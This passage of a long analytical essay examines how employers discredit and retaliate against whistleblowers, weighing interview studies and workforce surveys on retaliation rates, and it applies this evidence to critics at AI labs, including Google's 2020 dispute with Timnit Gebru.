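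He listed eight conditions. Suppose, for example, that a maker of car parts dismisses an engineer who told a newspaper about failed brake tests after her managers ignored her reports. The chief executive writes to all staff: "After a thorough investigation, we have ended the employment of an engineer who leaked confidential information. Our customers trust us with their designs, and every one of us has a duty to protect that trust."

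| Garfinkel's condition | How the message could meet it |
|---|---|
| The act and the person must seem out of the ordinary | A "thorough investigation" makes this sound unlike the careless sharing of files that goes on every week |
| Both must be examples of a type, which the audience understands through its opposite and cannot decently prefer | The engineer becomes a leaker, the opposite of a trustworthy colleague, and nobody can openly side with leakers |
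| The speaker must act as a public figure and not as a private person | The chief executive writes as "we" |
| The speaker must denounce in the name of the group's highest values | The message appeals to customers' trust |
| The speaker must have the right to speak for those values, and must not rely on a personal grievance | The chief executive's position gives that right, and the message leaves out any embarrassment that the article caused |
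| The audience must see the speaker as a supporter of those values | This depends on the chief executive's reputation, and fails if staff know that executives leak too |
| Both speaker and audience must feel distant from the person | The message omits her name, her years of service and what she worked on |
| The person must end up outside the legitimate order | She has lost her job, and a later instruction not to contact her would complete the separation |

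The message does not mention brakes. Under the second condition, the denunciation has to leave out whatever was particular about the case, including the reports her managers ignored, which were her reasons for going to the newspaper. Malle and colleagues found that observers already tend to leave out reasons when they explain other people's actions, and this message does not tell readers what hers were.

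Garfinkel presented no data, and he was probably too strict in saying that a denunciation fails if any condition is missing. Many dismissal notices do some damage with one bland sentence. His conditions help to explain why a denunciation persuades people, but they do not show whether it is true. They apply equally well to a message about an engineer who really had sold designs to a competitor.

He pointed out that it makes a big difference whether someone can answer a charge at once or has to wait until the denunciation is over. Social media has shortened the wait for those who are free to speak, but an employee with a confidentiality agreement or a pending lawsuit may have to stay silent for months while people come to accept the first account.

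### Colleagues, future employers and the press

Many of the whistleblowers Alford met had expected trouble from their bosses, but were surprised when colleagues of twenty or thirty years crossed the hall to avoid them or stopped taking their calls. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War to the newspapers in 1971, said that former colleagues regarded him with wonder, as if he were an astronaut who had cut his own lifeline.

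Alford's explanation resembles the one that Monin and colleagues tested on people who had gone along with a dubious task. He argued that whistleblowers, if they are not simply malcontents, expose everyone else's cowardice. He also suggested a fear of contamination, which is harder to test. Michael, a pseudonymous American who reported money-laundering at his firm, avoided his old friends there for a more practical reason. He expected managers to question them if they had been out with him the night before. Some of the distance between a critic and former colleagues may therefore come from caution, or even kindness, on both sides.

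The next employer usually hears about the dispute but not the details. One whistleblower told Alford that nobody would hire him because they were all afraid of someone who might "commit the truth". Even a hiring manager who thinks the applicant was right may fear being the subject of the next complaint.

Newspapers and broadcasters can also spread the label. In *Media Portray Whistleblowers as Untrustworthy, Contributing to Stigma and Isolation*, Meghan Van Portfliet blames press portrayals for part of the harm. Yet Alford told Maryland Today that most whistleblowers want publicity more than anything else, because they believe it protects them. Some of his interviewees refused to sign his confidentiality agreement because they wanted their stories made public. Both views can be right, since coverage helps the critic when journalists investigate the complaint but repeats the employer's label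 to a larger audience when they report only the feud.

### Why employers try to avoid looking unfair

An attack on a critic can damage the attacker. When police beat peaceful demonstrators, previously neutral onlookers often side with the demonstrators. Martin and Rifkin argue that something similar happens at work, which they call organisational jiu-jitsu. Observers may see two injustices, the original wrongdoing and the treatment of the person who reported it. Even colleagues who think the complaint is mistaken may object to the treatment.

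General Motors provides a famous example. After Ralph Nader exposed safety problems in cars, the company put him under surveillance and tried to undermine his credibility. When the public learned of this, his support grew. (Nader was an outside critic and not an employee, so he had no job for the company to take.)

In other writings, Martin groups the ways in which powerful people keep such outrage down under five headings:

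- **Cover-up:** managers hide what they have done, for instance by destroying documents or insisting on a silencing clause.
- **Devaluation:** they lower the critic's standing, so that fewer people care about the treatment.
- **Reinterpretation:** they describe the events differently, for instance by calling a dismissal a restructuring.
- **Official channels:** they send the dispute to a tribunal, an inspector or an internal procedure, which makes the outcome look fair.
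- **Intimidation:** they frighten the critic and possible supporters, or reward them for keeping quiet.

Official channels also belong on this list, and Martin and Rifkin think part of the problem is that whistleblowers often seek them out. A hearing can take years, and its audience may be a single judge. It turns a story about a powerful employer and a lone employee into a technical dispute between two apparently equal parties. In an Australian study they cite, by William De Maria and Cyrelle Jan, whistleblowers said official bodies had helped them in fewer than one in ten approaches. That figure reflects the whistleblowers' own opinion of the outcome, and a fair tribunal would also disappoint people whose allegations were false. Martin and Rifkin advise whistleblowers to use such bodies cautiously and to seek public support at the same time.

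Even employees who win their cases may gain little. Alford's book describes a chemist whose state agency fired him after he told a state senator about untested well water near dump sites. The civil service commission ordered the agency to take him back, but the agency gave him no work and an office that had once been a janitor's closet.

The theory of organisational jiu-jitsu is hard to test, as its proponents partly acknowledge, because most disputes never become public and nobody can observe whether an attack would have backfired. Martin and Rifkin infer the danger of backfire from the trouble managers take to avoid it, but managers who deny an allegation may simply believe it is false. Martin and Rifkin also describe the reverse case, in which an employee makes a spiteful and inaccurate attack and the employer responds with restraint, which should move sympathy towards the employer.

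### Mental health as a reason for disbelief

*Mental Heath [sic] as a Weapon* (Kenny, Fotaki and Scriver, 2018) is the most detailed study of how employers use the label of mental illness against whistleblowers. The researchers interviewed 22 whistleblowers in Europe and the United States, many of them from banks, and a psychiatrist who had worked with such people. They interviewed two participants twice, for a total of 25 interviews lasting between half an hour and two hours each. They found the first participants through online searches and whistleblower networks, and the others through introductions from those participants. Before each interview, they gathered newspaper articles and court transcripts about the case.

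The researcher who first read the transcripts had done none of the interviews and looked for whatever themes came up. Stress and mental health took up more than a quarter of the coded text. *Whistleblowers' mental health attacked by firms* (2016), a University of Warwick press release about an earlier version of the work, reported retaliation in all 25 cases, apparently counting interviews instead of people.

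The participants described three main ways mental health entered their disputes. Employers sometimes sent them for treatment. One man, whom the release calls John, said his employer had put him on psychiatric support to "pacify you as somebody with mental health issues", so that what he had said would have no validity. Experts also assessed some of them, and the findings could be used against them in a legal dispute. Tudor, who had been off sick with depression for three years, said his bank sent him specialists in giving legal evidence rather than doctors who treat patients. The authorities could also demand evaluations, as when prosecutors wanted three psychiatric evaluations of Ernst, a Swiss banker who had released data on tax evasion through WikiLeaks. He refused, partly because neither his lawyer nor an independent psychologist could attend. A court later reprimanded his bank for intimidating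 his family.

This evidence does not prove that the employers meant to discredit anyone, because the participants inferred the motive and the researchers did not interview the managers. An employer who offers counselling to a visibly distressed employee may be trying to help, and a bank facing a claim for psychological harm has a legitimate reason to seek a medical opinion. Tudor's suspicion is easier to understand given that he was by then in a legal fight with the people choosing the doctors.

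Losing one's job and friends is stressful, so critics become anxious or depressed after they complain. Whatever the organisation's motive, this distress then gives people a reason to doubt what the critics said before it began. Several participants hid their anger for this reason, and some asked the interviewers not to write about their symptoms even under a pseudonym. Tudor told friends that he had taken a redundancy package. But those who sued for retaliation needed evidence that it had harmed them, which was often their poor mental health. Their symptoms could support the claim for damages but also make them less credible as witnesses.

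Kenny and colleagues call this normative violence, a term from the philosopher Judith Butler. According to Butler, people depend on others to recognise them as somebody who counts, for example as a competent professional, and shared norms determine who can be recognised. Normative violence is the harm of being excluded by those norms. It makes further harm easier, because people object less to the mistreatment of someone who no longer counts. The whistleblowers lost their standing first as loyal employees and then as reliable witnesses. They also accepted the norm that excluded them, since they too saw mental illness as something to conceal.

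Readers can accept the account of how distress counts against a critic without accepting this theory of the self or the word "violence". The researchers acknowledge that they may have encouraged the whistleblowers to describe their experiences in medical terms. They chose the heading "mental health" for a wide range of painful experiences, presented it to participants at workshops and invited a psychiatrist to speak at one of them.

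### A risk manager at a British bank

One participant, whom the researchers call Peter, went through almost the whole sequence. He was a senior executive in charge of risk at a large British bank, and he led a team that examined the culture of its departments. Like safety staff at an AI lab, he was employed to find danger. He became worried about the risks staff were taking, especially in sales. He wrote repeated reports and tried to raise the problem with the board, and he was assured that the chief executive would deal with it.

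In September 2005 Peter came back from a holiday and learned that the bank had made him redundant. In this case the bank applied an official label early, and a mild one, since redundancy implies that the job has disappeared and is not a judgement of the person who held it. Peter refused to accept it, or in Goffman's terms to cool out, and brought a case against the bank, alleging that it had dismissed him because of his warnings.

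Attention turned to Peter only when the bank responded to his allegations by commissioning an independent report from its own audit firm. Kenny and colleagues write that the report was supposed to be about the malpractice he had described but was mostly about him, and that it found him unreasonable and difficult to work with. The report described him as "emotional and not reasoned, measured or coherent", according to the Warwick press release. Somebody then leaked the report to the press, including the *Financial Times*, so its description of him reached people who had never met him.

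Peter said the report devastated him. He slept badly, drank heavily and could not think straight. He learned that any display of anger would count against him. In the end he accepted a settlement, like many of the whistleblowers Martin and Rifkin discuss.

This account is largely Peter's own, and the report might have been right about his manner. But a risk manager can be hard to work with and still be right, and the report was meant to establish whether the bank's sales staff were taking dangerous risks. Near and Miceli's disgruntled employee at the nuclear plant was in a similar position, although in Peter's case there was an investigation, which was mostly about him. The auditors who investigated also had a conflict of interest, because a finding that the bank had ignored serious risks could have cast doubt on their own earlier work.

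### When the stigma fades or critics refuse it

The label "whistleblower" need not last for life, although the bleakest accounts suggest that it does. In *Resistance will be futile?*, Van Portfliet (2022) compares how two whistleblowers, one who accepted the name and one who eventually rejected it, dealt with people who stigmatised them and people who did not. She concludes that stigma is relational, meaning that it arises in some encounters and not in others. The word can even attract support, and a person can stop being "a whistleblower" and move on. With only two cases, the study cannot show how often this happens.

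For *Overcoming stigma*, Foxley interviewed 14 British whistleblowers in 2017. Most felt keenly that others had stigmatised them, but they expressed no shame about what they had done. "You lose your identity," said one, who had gone from respected professional to "somebody who has been cast in the gutter". They relied mainly on partners, relatives, close friends and people with similar experiences. They also valued coverage by a respected news organisation, because it independently supported their claims and reassured them that they were not mad. Foxley is a whistleblower himself and already knew some of the people he approached. He believed that this made them more open with him, and he tried to keep his own experience out of the conversations.

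Support from powerful people can keep an organisation from discrediting a critic. Hugh DeWitt, a physicist at the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, publicly criticised its managers' opposition to a ban on nuclear tests. When they pressured him, prominent people outside the laboratory defended him and the managers backed down, according to Martin and Rifkin. An unknown technician with the same opinions would probably have fared worse. How critics are treated may therefore depend more on their reputation and connections than on whether they are right.

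### What colleagues learn

Employees also learn from how their organisation treats a critic. In 2000, the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken introduced the term "organisational silence" for a widespread reluctance among employees to speak up about problems. They argued that it comes from a shared belief that speaking up is useless or dangerous. They traced this belief to managers who fear negative feedback, and who assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers tend to keep decisions at the top and provide few ways to send bad news upwards. Employees tell one another what happened to colleagues who spoke up, and may come to overestimate the danger. The paper proposed this theory but did not test it.

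Punishing a critic strengthens colleagues' belief that speaking out is dangerous, whether or not managers intend this. Brink's *Where Were the Whistleblowers When You Need Them?* describes the effect on employees who kept quiet and watched the punishment as more insidious than the harm to the whistleblower. Alford (1999), in *Whistle-Blowers*, went further and argued that organisations sacrifice the whistleblower to prevent an "epidemic" of moral responsibility. That purpose is very hard to prove, and the supervisors who fired Jennifer Long do not seem to have had it in mind.

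CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* (2012) reports that in a 2011 American survey, 46% of workers who saw wrongdoing but did not report it gave fear of retaliation as the reason. The others must have had different reasons, such as doubting that a report would do any good.

Organisational silence makes the individual explanation look better supported than it is. Suppose ten engineers share a concern, one of them reports it, and the company fires her. The other nine then have a strong reason to say nothing. To an outsider, she looks like the only engineer who was worried, and the company can truthfully say that no one else has complained.

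### Whose accounts these are

Nearly all of this research relies on people who say that their employers harmed them. Alford found many of his interviewees through a support group, and Kenny and colleagues used advocacy networks. Employees who reported a problem and saw it fixed have no reason to join either. Alford also builds this selection into his definition. He imagines a nurse who reports that staff are careless about washing their hands. The hospital arranges training and installs alcohol dispensers, and the nurse goes back to work. Alford does not count this as whistleblowing, because whistleblowers are "defined by the retaliation they receive". Near and Miceli's definition would probably include the nurse. A researcher who uses Alford's definition cannot present retaliation as a finding about whistleblowers, because the definition excludes anyone who escaped it.

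In *Don't blow the whistle!* (2025), Martin concedes that the people who contact Whistleblowers Australia, a support organisation, are "not a fair sample", because those who got a prompt and effective response do not call. He replies that their stories are still strikingly consistent, whether they come from soldiers, teachers or church members. This is good evidence that the process isn't peculiar to one industry, but weaker evidence about how common it is, because an organisation for people with unresolved complaints will hear them from every industry. Members of a support group may also learn from one another how to tell their stories.

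Documents and outside decisions answer the objection better, and some cases have them. The IRS list of 33 faults, the report on Peter and the court's reprimand of Ernst's bank do not depend entirely on a whistleblower's memory. Evidence from the other side also helps. Martin and Rifkin report that when the sociologist Robert Jackall asked American corporate managers about reprisals against whistleblowers, most said the whistleblowers deserved them because they had not played by the rules of corporate life. These managers did not dispute that the reprisals happened.

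The studies are least informative about critics who were wrong. In his review of Alford's book, Martin complained that it left out some of the people who approach whistleblower groups, including those with dubious claims and those who speak out mainly to protect themselves. An employer facing a false accusation would also deny it, examine the accuser's record and warn staff about confidentiality. From outside, this can look the same as discrediting an honest critic. The difference is more likely to show in what the employer did about the allegation, such as whether anyone independent investigated it.

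## What surveys show about who speaks up and who is punished

Surveys of a whole workforce include employees who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, and employees whose managers thanked them for a report. This helps show how whistleblowers differ from their colleagues and how many come to no harm, which interviews with members of support groups cannot show. Most workforce surveys are of government departments or large companies. The few surveys of AI workers cover fear or workload, and none gives a rate of retaliation.

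### Testing the "disgruntled employee"

A survey could test the claim that critics are disgruntled employees. If grievance drives people to report wrongdoing, whistleblowers should have been less happy in their jobs, or worse at them, than colleagues who saw similar wrongdoing and said nothing. Whistleblowers must be compared with these silent observers because seeing wrongdoing could itself make people less happy at work.

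Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. They separated studies of whether people said they would report wrongdoing from studies of whether people had reported it. The whistleblower's traits, the workplace and the type of wrongdoing were all more strongly linked to the intention to report than to actual reporting. People who had reported tended to be good performers in higher positions, but these associations were weak.

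*Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes part of their reasoning, that older, long-serving and senior employees "are more likely to have the commitment and power" to speak up. On this view, the typical whistleblower has a stake in the organisation and expects managers to listen, which is nearly the opposite of a disgruntled employee. The meta-analysis also found that people who were closer to the wrongdoer said they were more willing to report, although one might expect friendship to hold them back.

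A 1999 study by Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe compared 394 American whistleblowers with 218 silent observers. Down To Earth's *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*, an interview about the study, describes whistleblowing as more common among high performers. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that poor performers complain to protect themselves, though some surely do.

A poll asking AI lab staff whether they would report hypothetical misconduct would tend to make character look more important than it is. Ticking "I would report this" carries no risk, so the answer mostly reflects what people value. Whether they would report a real manager also depends on their mortgages, their allies and the strength of their evidence. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, points out that researchers often repeat this worry about hypothetical questions and student samples, but have seldom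 tested it since the 2005 meta-analysis.

The largest test of whether whistleblowers are unusual people comes from Australia. A team led by A. J. Brown of Griffith University surveyed 23,000 public servants in 118 agencies in 2006 and 2007, and 7,663 replied. In the first results (Crime and Corruption Commission Queensland, 2007), 71% of respondents had seen wrongdoing in the previous two years, and 28% had formally reported the most serious case they saw. The team counted 20% of all respondents as whistleblowers, and 12% as public-interest whistleblowers, who had reported matters such as corruption or maladministration.

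The one in five public servants who made reports cannot all be misfits, and Brown concluded that whistleblowing was "clearly not confined to rare acts of 'troublemaking'". But these were mostly reports inside an agency. Only a handful of employees resign from a company in front of millions of people, and those who do could still be unusual.

Researchers also tried to distinguish Australian whistleblowers from silent observers statistically, using age, gender, length of service, job satisfaction, trust in management, willingness to do more than the job requires, and several facts about the situation. Individual initiative, a general readiness to report and fear of reprisals helped to separate the two groups. Job satisfaction and trust in management, the two measures closest to being "disgruntled", did not. This partly supports the individual explanation, since initiative is a personal trait,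 although it is one that most employers want.

Circumstances also affect who reports. Fieger and Rice (2018), in *Whistle-blowing in the Australian Public Service*, found that people in small organisations were less likely to report. This may be partly because colleagues can more easily guess who complained in a small group, and a lab's safety team may have only a few dozen members. Fieger and Rice also found that reporting differed from what they expected among staff from non-English-speaking backgrounds and in some occupations.

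### When discontent follows the complaint

Nearly all these surveys take place after people have reported, so a result of whistleblowing can look like its cause. Suppose 100 whistleblowers and 100 silent observers all rated their jobs 7 out of 10 before anyone complained. Managers then punish 22 of the whistleblowers, whose ratings fall to 2, and nobody else's rating changes. In a survey the following year, the whistleblowers' ratings would average 5.9 and the silent observers' 7. An analyst who saw only that survey could wrongly conclude that unhappy people become whistleblowers.

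Performance reviews have the same problem, because a poor review written after a complaint may itself be retaliation, as the tax agency's list of Jennifer Long's 33 faults suggests. Fear of reprisals, which helped distinguish the two Australian groups, could also have changed after people reported, since those whose reports went well have less reason to be afraid.

In *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell report a 2018 survey of 92 whistleblowers, conducted for a project funded by Britain's Economic and Social Research Council. Two thirds said their mental health had become worse or much worse, and a similar share said the same of their physical health. Every respondent linked the change in their health to speaking up.

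Memory can also bias accounts in the whistleblower's favour, because someone whose employer treated them badly may remember the years before as happier than they were. The best evidence is a record from before the first complaint, such as an old appraisal or staff survey. For a critic at an AI lab, such a record would be much stronger evidence than a colleague's recollection of how the critic seemed in the last month.

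### How often employers retaliate

Published rates of retaliation against whistleblowers range from under 10% to over 80%. The surveys most useful to an ordinary employee sample the whole workforce. They include Brown's in Australia, the National Business Ethics Survey of American workers, and the surveys of US federal employees in the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011). Other researchers started from people already known as whistleblowers, including Rothschild and Miethe, and the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales in a 2010 paper on alleged frauds at large American companies.

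| Source | Whistleblowers covered | Rate | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and Corruption Commission Queensland | About 1,500 Australian public servants, 2006–07 | 22% said managers or colleagues treated them badly | Too low, because people who had lost their jobs were no longer there to answer |
| National Business Ethics Survey | American workers who had reported misconduct, 2011 | 22% said they suffered retaliation | Mixes minor reports with serious ones |
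| Merit Systems Protection Board | US federal employees who thought others had identified them as the source, 1992 and 2010 | About a third perceived threats or acts of reprisal | Higher than for all who reported, because it leaves out those whose identity stayed secret |
| Rothschild and Miethe, in Down To Earth | 394 American whistleblowers | 69% of those who reported internally, and 84% of those who went outside, were fired or had to resign or retire | Probably too high, because well-known disputes are easier to find |
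| Dyck, Morse and Zingales | Employees named in US corporate fraud cases, 1996–2004 | 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed | Too high, because it covers only frauds that became public and employees who gave their names |
| Kenny and colleagues | 92 whistleblowers, mostly in the US and UK, 2018 | 63% said their employer dismissed them | Too high by design, because only people who had left their role could take part |

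These figures conflict less than they appear to, because most of the difference can come from how researchers find whistleblowers. Suppose that 1,000 employees report wrongdoing and their managers punish 220 of them. If one in five of those punished later contacts an advocacy group, compared with one in fifty of the rest, the group hears from 44 punished employees and about 16 others. A researcher who recruits through the group will find a retaliation rate of 73%, while one who surveys the whole workforce will find 22%.

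Kenny and colleagues recruited participants through advocacy groups and then through those participants' own contacts. They suggest that their figures could understate the harm, since people with such contacts get more support than isolated whistleblowers. That may be true of the harm to each person, but the sample is still not representative of everyone who reports a problem.

Rates also depend on what counts as retaliation. The Australian figure includes ostracism and unusually close scrutiny of someone's work, while Rothschild and Miethe's counts only people who lost their jobs, so the real gap is wider than 22% against 69% suggests. But a survey of current staff misses anyone who has already been dismissed, and it cannot show how many such people there were.

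Confusion about the denominator can make a modest finding look alarming. CFA Institute reported that 31% of whistleblowers suffered physical attacks on their property in 2011. This cannot be right if only 22% suffered any retaliation. The 31% makes sense as a share of those who suffered retaliation, which would be about 7% of everyone who had reported. CFA Institute also reported that retaliation had increased by 83% in five years. That accurately describes a rise from 12% to 22% of those who reported, but it sounds more alarming than the two percentages do.

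At the low end, Marcia Miceli, who co-wrote a study described in *Whistle-blowers face retaliation*, put the share of respondents who had experienced retaliation at about 8%. The rate among whistleblowers would have been higher if some respondents had never reported anything.

The risk of punishment also depends on what someone reports. *The mistreatment of whistleblowers* (2011), a blog post, argues that averages hide the danger of reporting something that would disgrace the organisation or one of its senior officers. Employers pay for hotlines because they want to know when someone is stealing from them. The post cites a 2007 survey of more than 5,400 companies in 40 countries by the auditors PricewaterhouseCoopers, in which whistleblowers had reported 43% of the frauds that companies detected. A researcher who says that the employer's main product is dangerous is not helping the employer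 in the way that an accountant does by reporting a colleague's false invoices, so the average rate of punishment probably understates the risk for critics at AI labs. However, the post gives no measured rate for such cases.

### Which whistleblowers fare worst

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran concluded that circumstances might predict retaliation best. This favours a structural explanation of punishment, even if individual initiative partly explains who reports. In Miceli's study, retaliation was more likely when stopping the wrongdoing would hurt the company's performance or when the wrongdoing had harmed the public. Whistleblowers whose complaints were unresolved also fared worse. She suggested that managers might punish anonymous whistleblowers more because managers could see them as cowardly traitors who had given the company no chance to respond.

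A 2008 study by Michael Rehg, with Miceli and others, found that women suffered more retaliation than men. "Even if the woman had significant power within the organization, she still wasn't protected," Miceli said in a press release from INFORMS, which published the study. Women also suffered harsher retaliation when the wrongdoing was more serious. Both men and women suffered more retaliation when they had less support from others at work.

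Much of the retaliation was too minor to attract public notice. According to the release, 15% of those who reported retaliation had received a poor appraisal, 14% had come under closer scrutiny, 11% said that co-workers had stopped socialising with them, and 10% had managers who withheld information they needed to do their jobs. A company could do any of these things to a safety researcher and still truthfully say that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

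Retaliation rates also vary with how employees report. In one American survey, 17% of employees who went first to their supervisor experienced retaliation, compared with 27% of those who went to upper management and 40% of those who used a company hotline. The higher rate for hotlines may reflect when employees use them. Employees may save them for complaints about a powerful person, or turn to them when the supervisor has already ignored the problem, and both situations are risky whichever channel they use.

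Australian evidence also suggests that supervisors matter. IBAC, an anti-corruption agency in the state of Victoria, described in its newsletter research on public, private and not-for-profit organisations. The research found that whistleblowers suffered less where the culture was supportive and their managers backed them. The sector did not make much difference, and neither did official whistleblowing procedures by themselves. If this also holds at AI labs, a published whistleblowing policy is a poor guide to how a team leader will treat someone who delays a launch.

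### What speaking up costs people who leave

Losing a job over a complaint can harm people for years. Kenny and colleagues put the average total cost at £216,987 per person, including lost income, legal fees and medical bills. Those who had been out of work went without a job for an average of three and a half years. Of the 77 people who answered a question about blacklisting, about seven in ten said it had happened to them, and most of these said they had seen written proof.

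The averages combine very different outcomes. Of the sixty people who gave their earnings from before and after speaking up, forty earned less afterward and eleven earned more. The reported average fall in earnings, 67%, is probably a mistake. Only two thirds of these people earned less, so they would all have had to lose practically all their earnings to produce that average.

A much larger American study found smaller losses. It followed up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue over fraud against the government and keep part of any money recovered. The study drew on lawsuits, a professional networking site and background checks rather than volunteers. Whistleblowers' annual income fell by about 8.6%, or $6,500, over the long term, and the study found no evidence of social harm to them. They could expect to receive about $140,000 for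 reporting. These people are not typical either, since they had a case strong enough to take to court and the possibility of a reward. But their smaller losses are a reason not to assume that the worst documented outcomes are the usual result of speaking up.

### What many internal complaints say about a company

Managers sometimes see a large number of complaints as a sign of trouble in the company or in the people it hires. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) tested whether complaints predict trouble, using nearly two million reports made to the internal systems of more than 1,000 companies listed on American stock markets. NAVEX Global, which runs these systems, provided the data.

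Companies that received more reports went on to have fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and the amounts were smaller. The researchers had expected this result if reports alerted managers to problems early enough to fix them, and the opposite if companies with more reports had more wrongdoing.

Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* describes an earlier, 2018 version of the research, in which an increase of one standard deviation in use of the system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years. An increase of that size would move a company from the middle of the group to a level that only about one in six companies exceeds.

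This association may arise because well-run companies both encourage reports and break fewer laws, not because the reports prevent anything. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the view that complaints are mostly noise from unhappy staff. Stubben and Welch took seriously the possibility that poor performers file frivolous complaints to protect themselves from dismissal. If most complaints were of this kind, companies that received more complaints should have had no fewer lawsuits than their peers.

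The kinds of reports in the study limit what it implies for AI. About 55% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8% workplace safety, and less than 1% accounting. It is harder to settle whether a model is safe to release than whether an expense claim was falsified.

### Surveys of people who work in AI

No published survey appears to compare critics at frontier labs with their silent colleagues, or to measure how often the labs retaliate. Existing surveys mostly measure fear, often among people in other jobs.

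In an October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity or vesting, the schedule on which they come to own shares promised as pay.

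The 82% figure is easy to misread because the question covered worries about a system's capability or accuracy as well as its safety. Respondents could also answer yes if they had held back in a single meeting in their whole career, which most people in any profession have done. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than the staff of frontier labs. The answers about blacklisting and shares are more informative because they show what respondents thought they could lose, but they don't show how often retaliation happens.

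Surveys of people who merely use AI at work are less direct evidence about how labs treat critics. HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work* reported on a 2026 survey of 2,400 executives and employees. Fear of retaliation made 30% of the employees feel unsafe telling their employer about an AI system's harmful or unethical conduct, while 90% of the executives thought staff were comfortable raising such concerns. If lab executives are similarly mistaken about their staff, they could sincerely describe a critic as the only person with a problem.

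Some research does include lab employees, but it collects testimony, so it cannot show how often employees speak up or are punished. *AI Workers' Inquiry 2026* (PyTorchKR, 2026) describes a report by the British trade union United Tech & Allied Workers. The report's interviewees included frontier-lab researchers, and its main finding was that AI redistributes and intensifies work more often than it removes it. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covers worries that lab staff had shared for a report commissioned by the US government. Such accounts show that some insiders are worried, as the public resignations already had.

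One lab insider interviewed by AIWI and quoted in *Call on AI Companies* expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" from using official channels. Another did not know the company's procedures well and felt uncomfortable even asking about them. These are two people's expectations, but they resemble the poor appraisals and closer scrutiny in Rehg's study more than the dismissals that reach the news.

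AIWI has also compiled the cases of six named AI whistleblowers, including Timnit Gebru at Google and Shane Jones, who raised concerns about an image generator at Microsoft. All six tried internal channels first, and in every case the company changed something afterwards. This is evidence against the idea that critics go straight to the press. But six well-known disputes are a poor guide to other cases, and a complaint that changed nothing would have been less likely to become well known.

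AIWI and Coventry University have designed an anonymous survey that may provide better data. It is for employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI, and AIWI has promised to publish a report. Its questions cover what concerns employees have, what stops them from raising those concerns and how their employers handle them. It also includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer, to screen out impostors. But respondents do not have to say where they work, and AIWI will not compare companies, so the results may not show whether one lab treats its critics better than another. People with a grievance are also more likely to answer a survey from an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

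Researchers would probably need the labs' cooperation to get a fuller sample, and at least one company has been hostile. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that the company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after the group ran a campaign asking employees there whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

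## Answering criticism with a charge of misconduct

AI companies rarely say that they dismissed someone for criticising them. When a critic's dismissal becomes public, the company usually says that the employee broke a rule, most often one about confidential information, and the employee calls this an excuse. People then argue mostly about a file, a message or an inbox, and much less about the danger that worried the employee.

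Suppose a tester at a lab thinks a model is unsafe to release and sends some of her results to an outside expert for a second opinion, and the company finds out and fires her. Whether she had permission to send the results doesn't affect whether the model is safe, but outsiders can follow the question of permission far more easily, because most people know what a leak is and few can judge a safety test.

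The company holds the records, as it usually does in these disputes. To show that the results were harmless, the tester would have to publish them, which would repeat the offence. The company has a similar but milder problem, because proving that information was sensitive tends to mean revealing it. Lawyers also usually advise employers to say little about individual employees. The public therefore hears both the accusation and the denial without details.

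Confidentiality rules are often sensible, because labs have secrets worth stealing. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). If a lab exempted its critics from confidentiality, anyone caught with a stolen file would have a reason to claim a safety concern.

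Even when a rule is sensible, a company catches only the offenders it checks. Suppose a lab of 1,000 people forbids discussing work on private messaging apps, and 400 of them do it anyway. If the company inspects the phones of ten employees who have complained about safety, it will find about four offenders. It can fire them and truthfully say they broke the rule. The other 396 or so keep their jobs because nobody checked their phones. Safety researchers are especially exposed to such checks because much of their work involves talking to people outside the company.

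### Google's ethical AI group, 2020–2021

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a Google group that studied problems such as bias in AI systems. In 2020 they wrote a paper with outside academics about large language models, the kind of system that now powers chatbots and that Google was already using in its search engine. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), warned that training ever larger models used a great deal of energy, that the collections of training text were too large for anyone to check for prejudice, and that readers would mistake fluent output for understanding.

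Gebru said that a manager told her in November 2020 to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and wrote that she would agree a date to leave if Google refused. She also emailed a group of women colleagues and their allies, complaining about how the company had treated her and telling them that writing documents about diversity made no difference. On 2 December a manager replied that Google accepted her resignation immediately, because parts of the group email did not fit what it expected of someone in her position. Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

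Jeff Dean, who then headed Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had gone to internal review a day before its deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks. He also said it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. The complaints about the deadline and the group email concerned Gebru's conduct, whereas the complaint about missing research concerned the paper and could be checked by other specialists.

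Some people who knew the review process disputed that Google normally enforced it this way. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of their literature reviews. William Fitzgerald, who had handled such reviews in Google's press office, said the company never punished researchers for skipping the process. That month, Dave and Dastin (2020) reported for Reuters in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* that Google had added a further review for "sensitive topics" that year and, in at least three cases, had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

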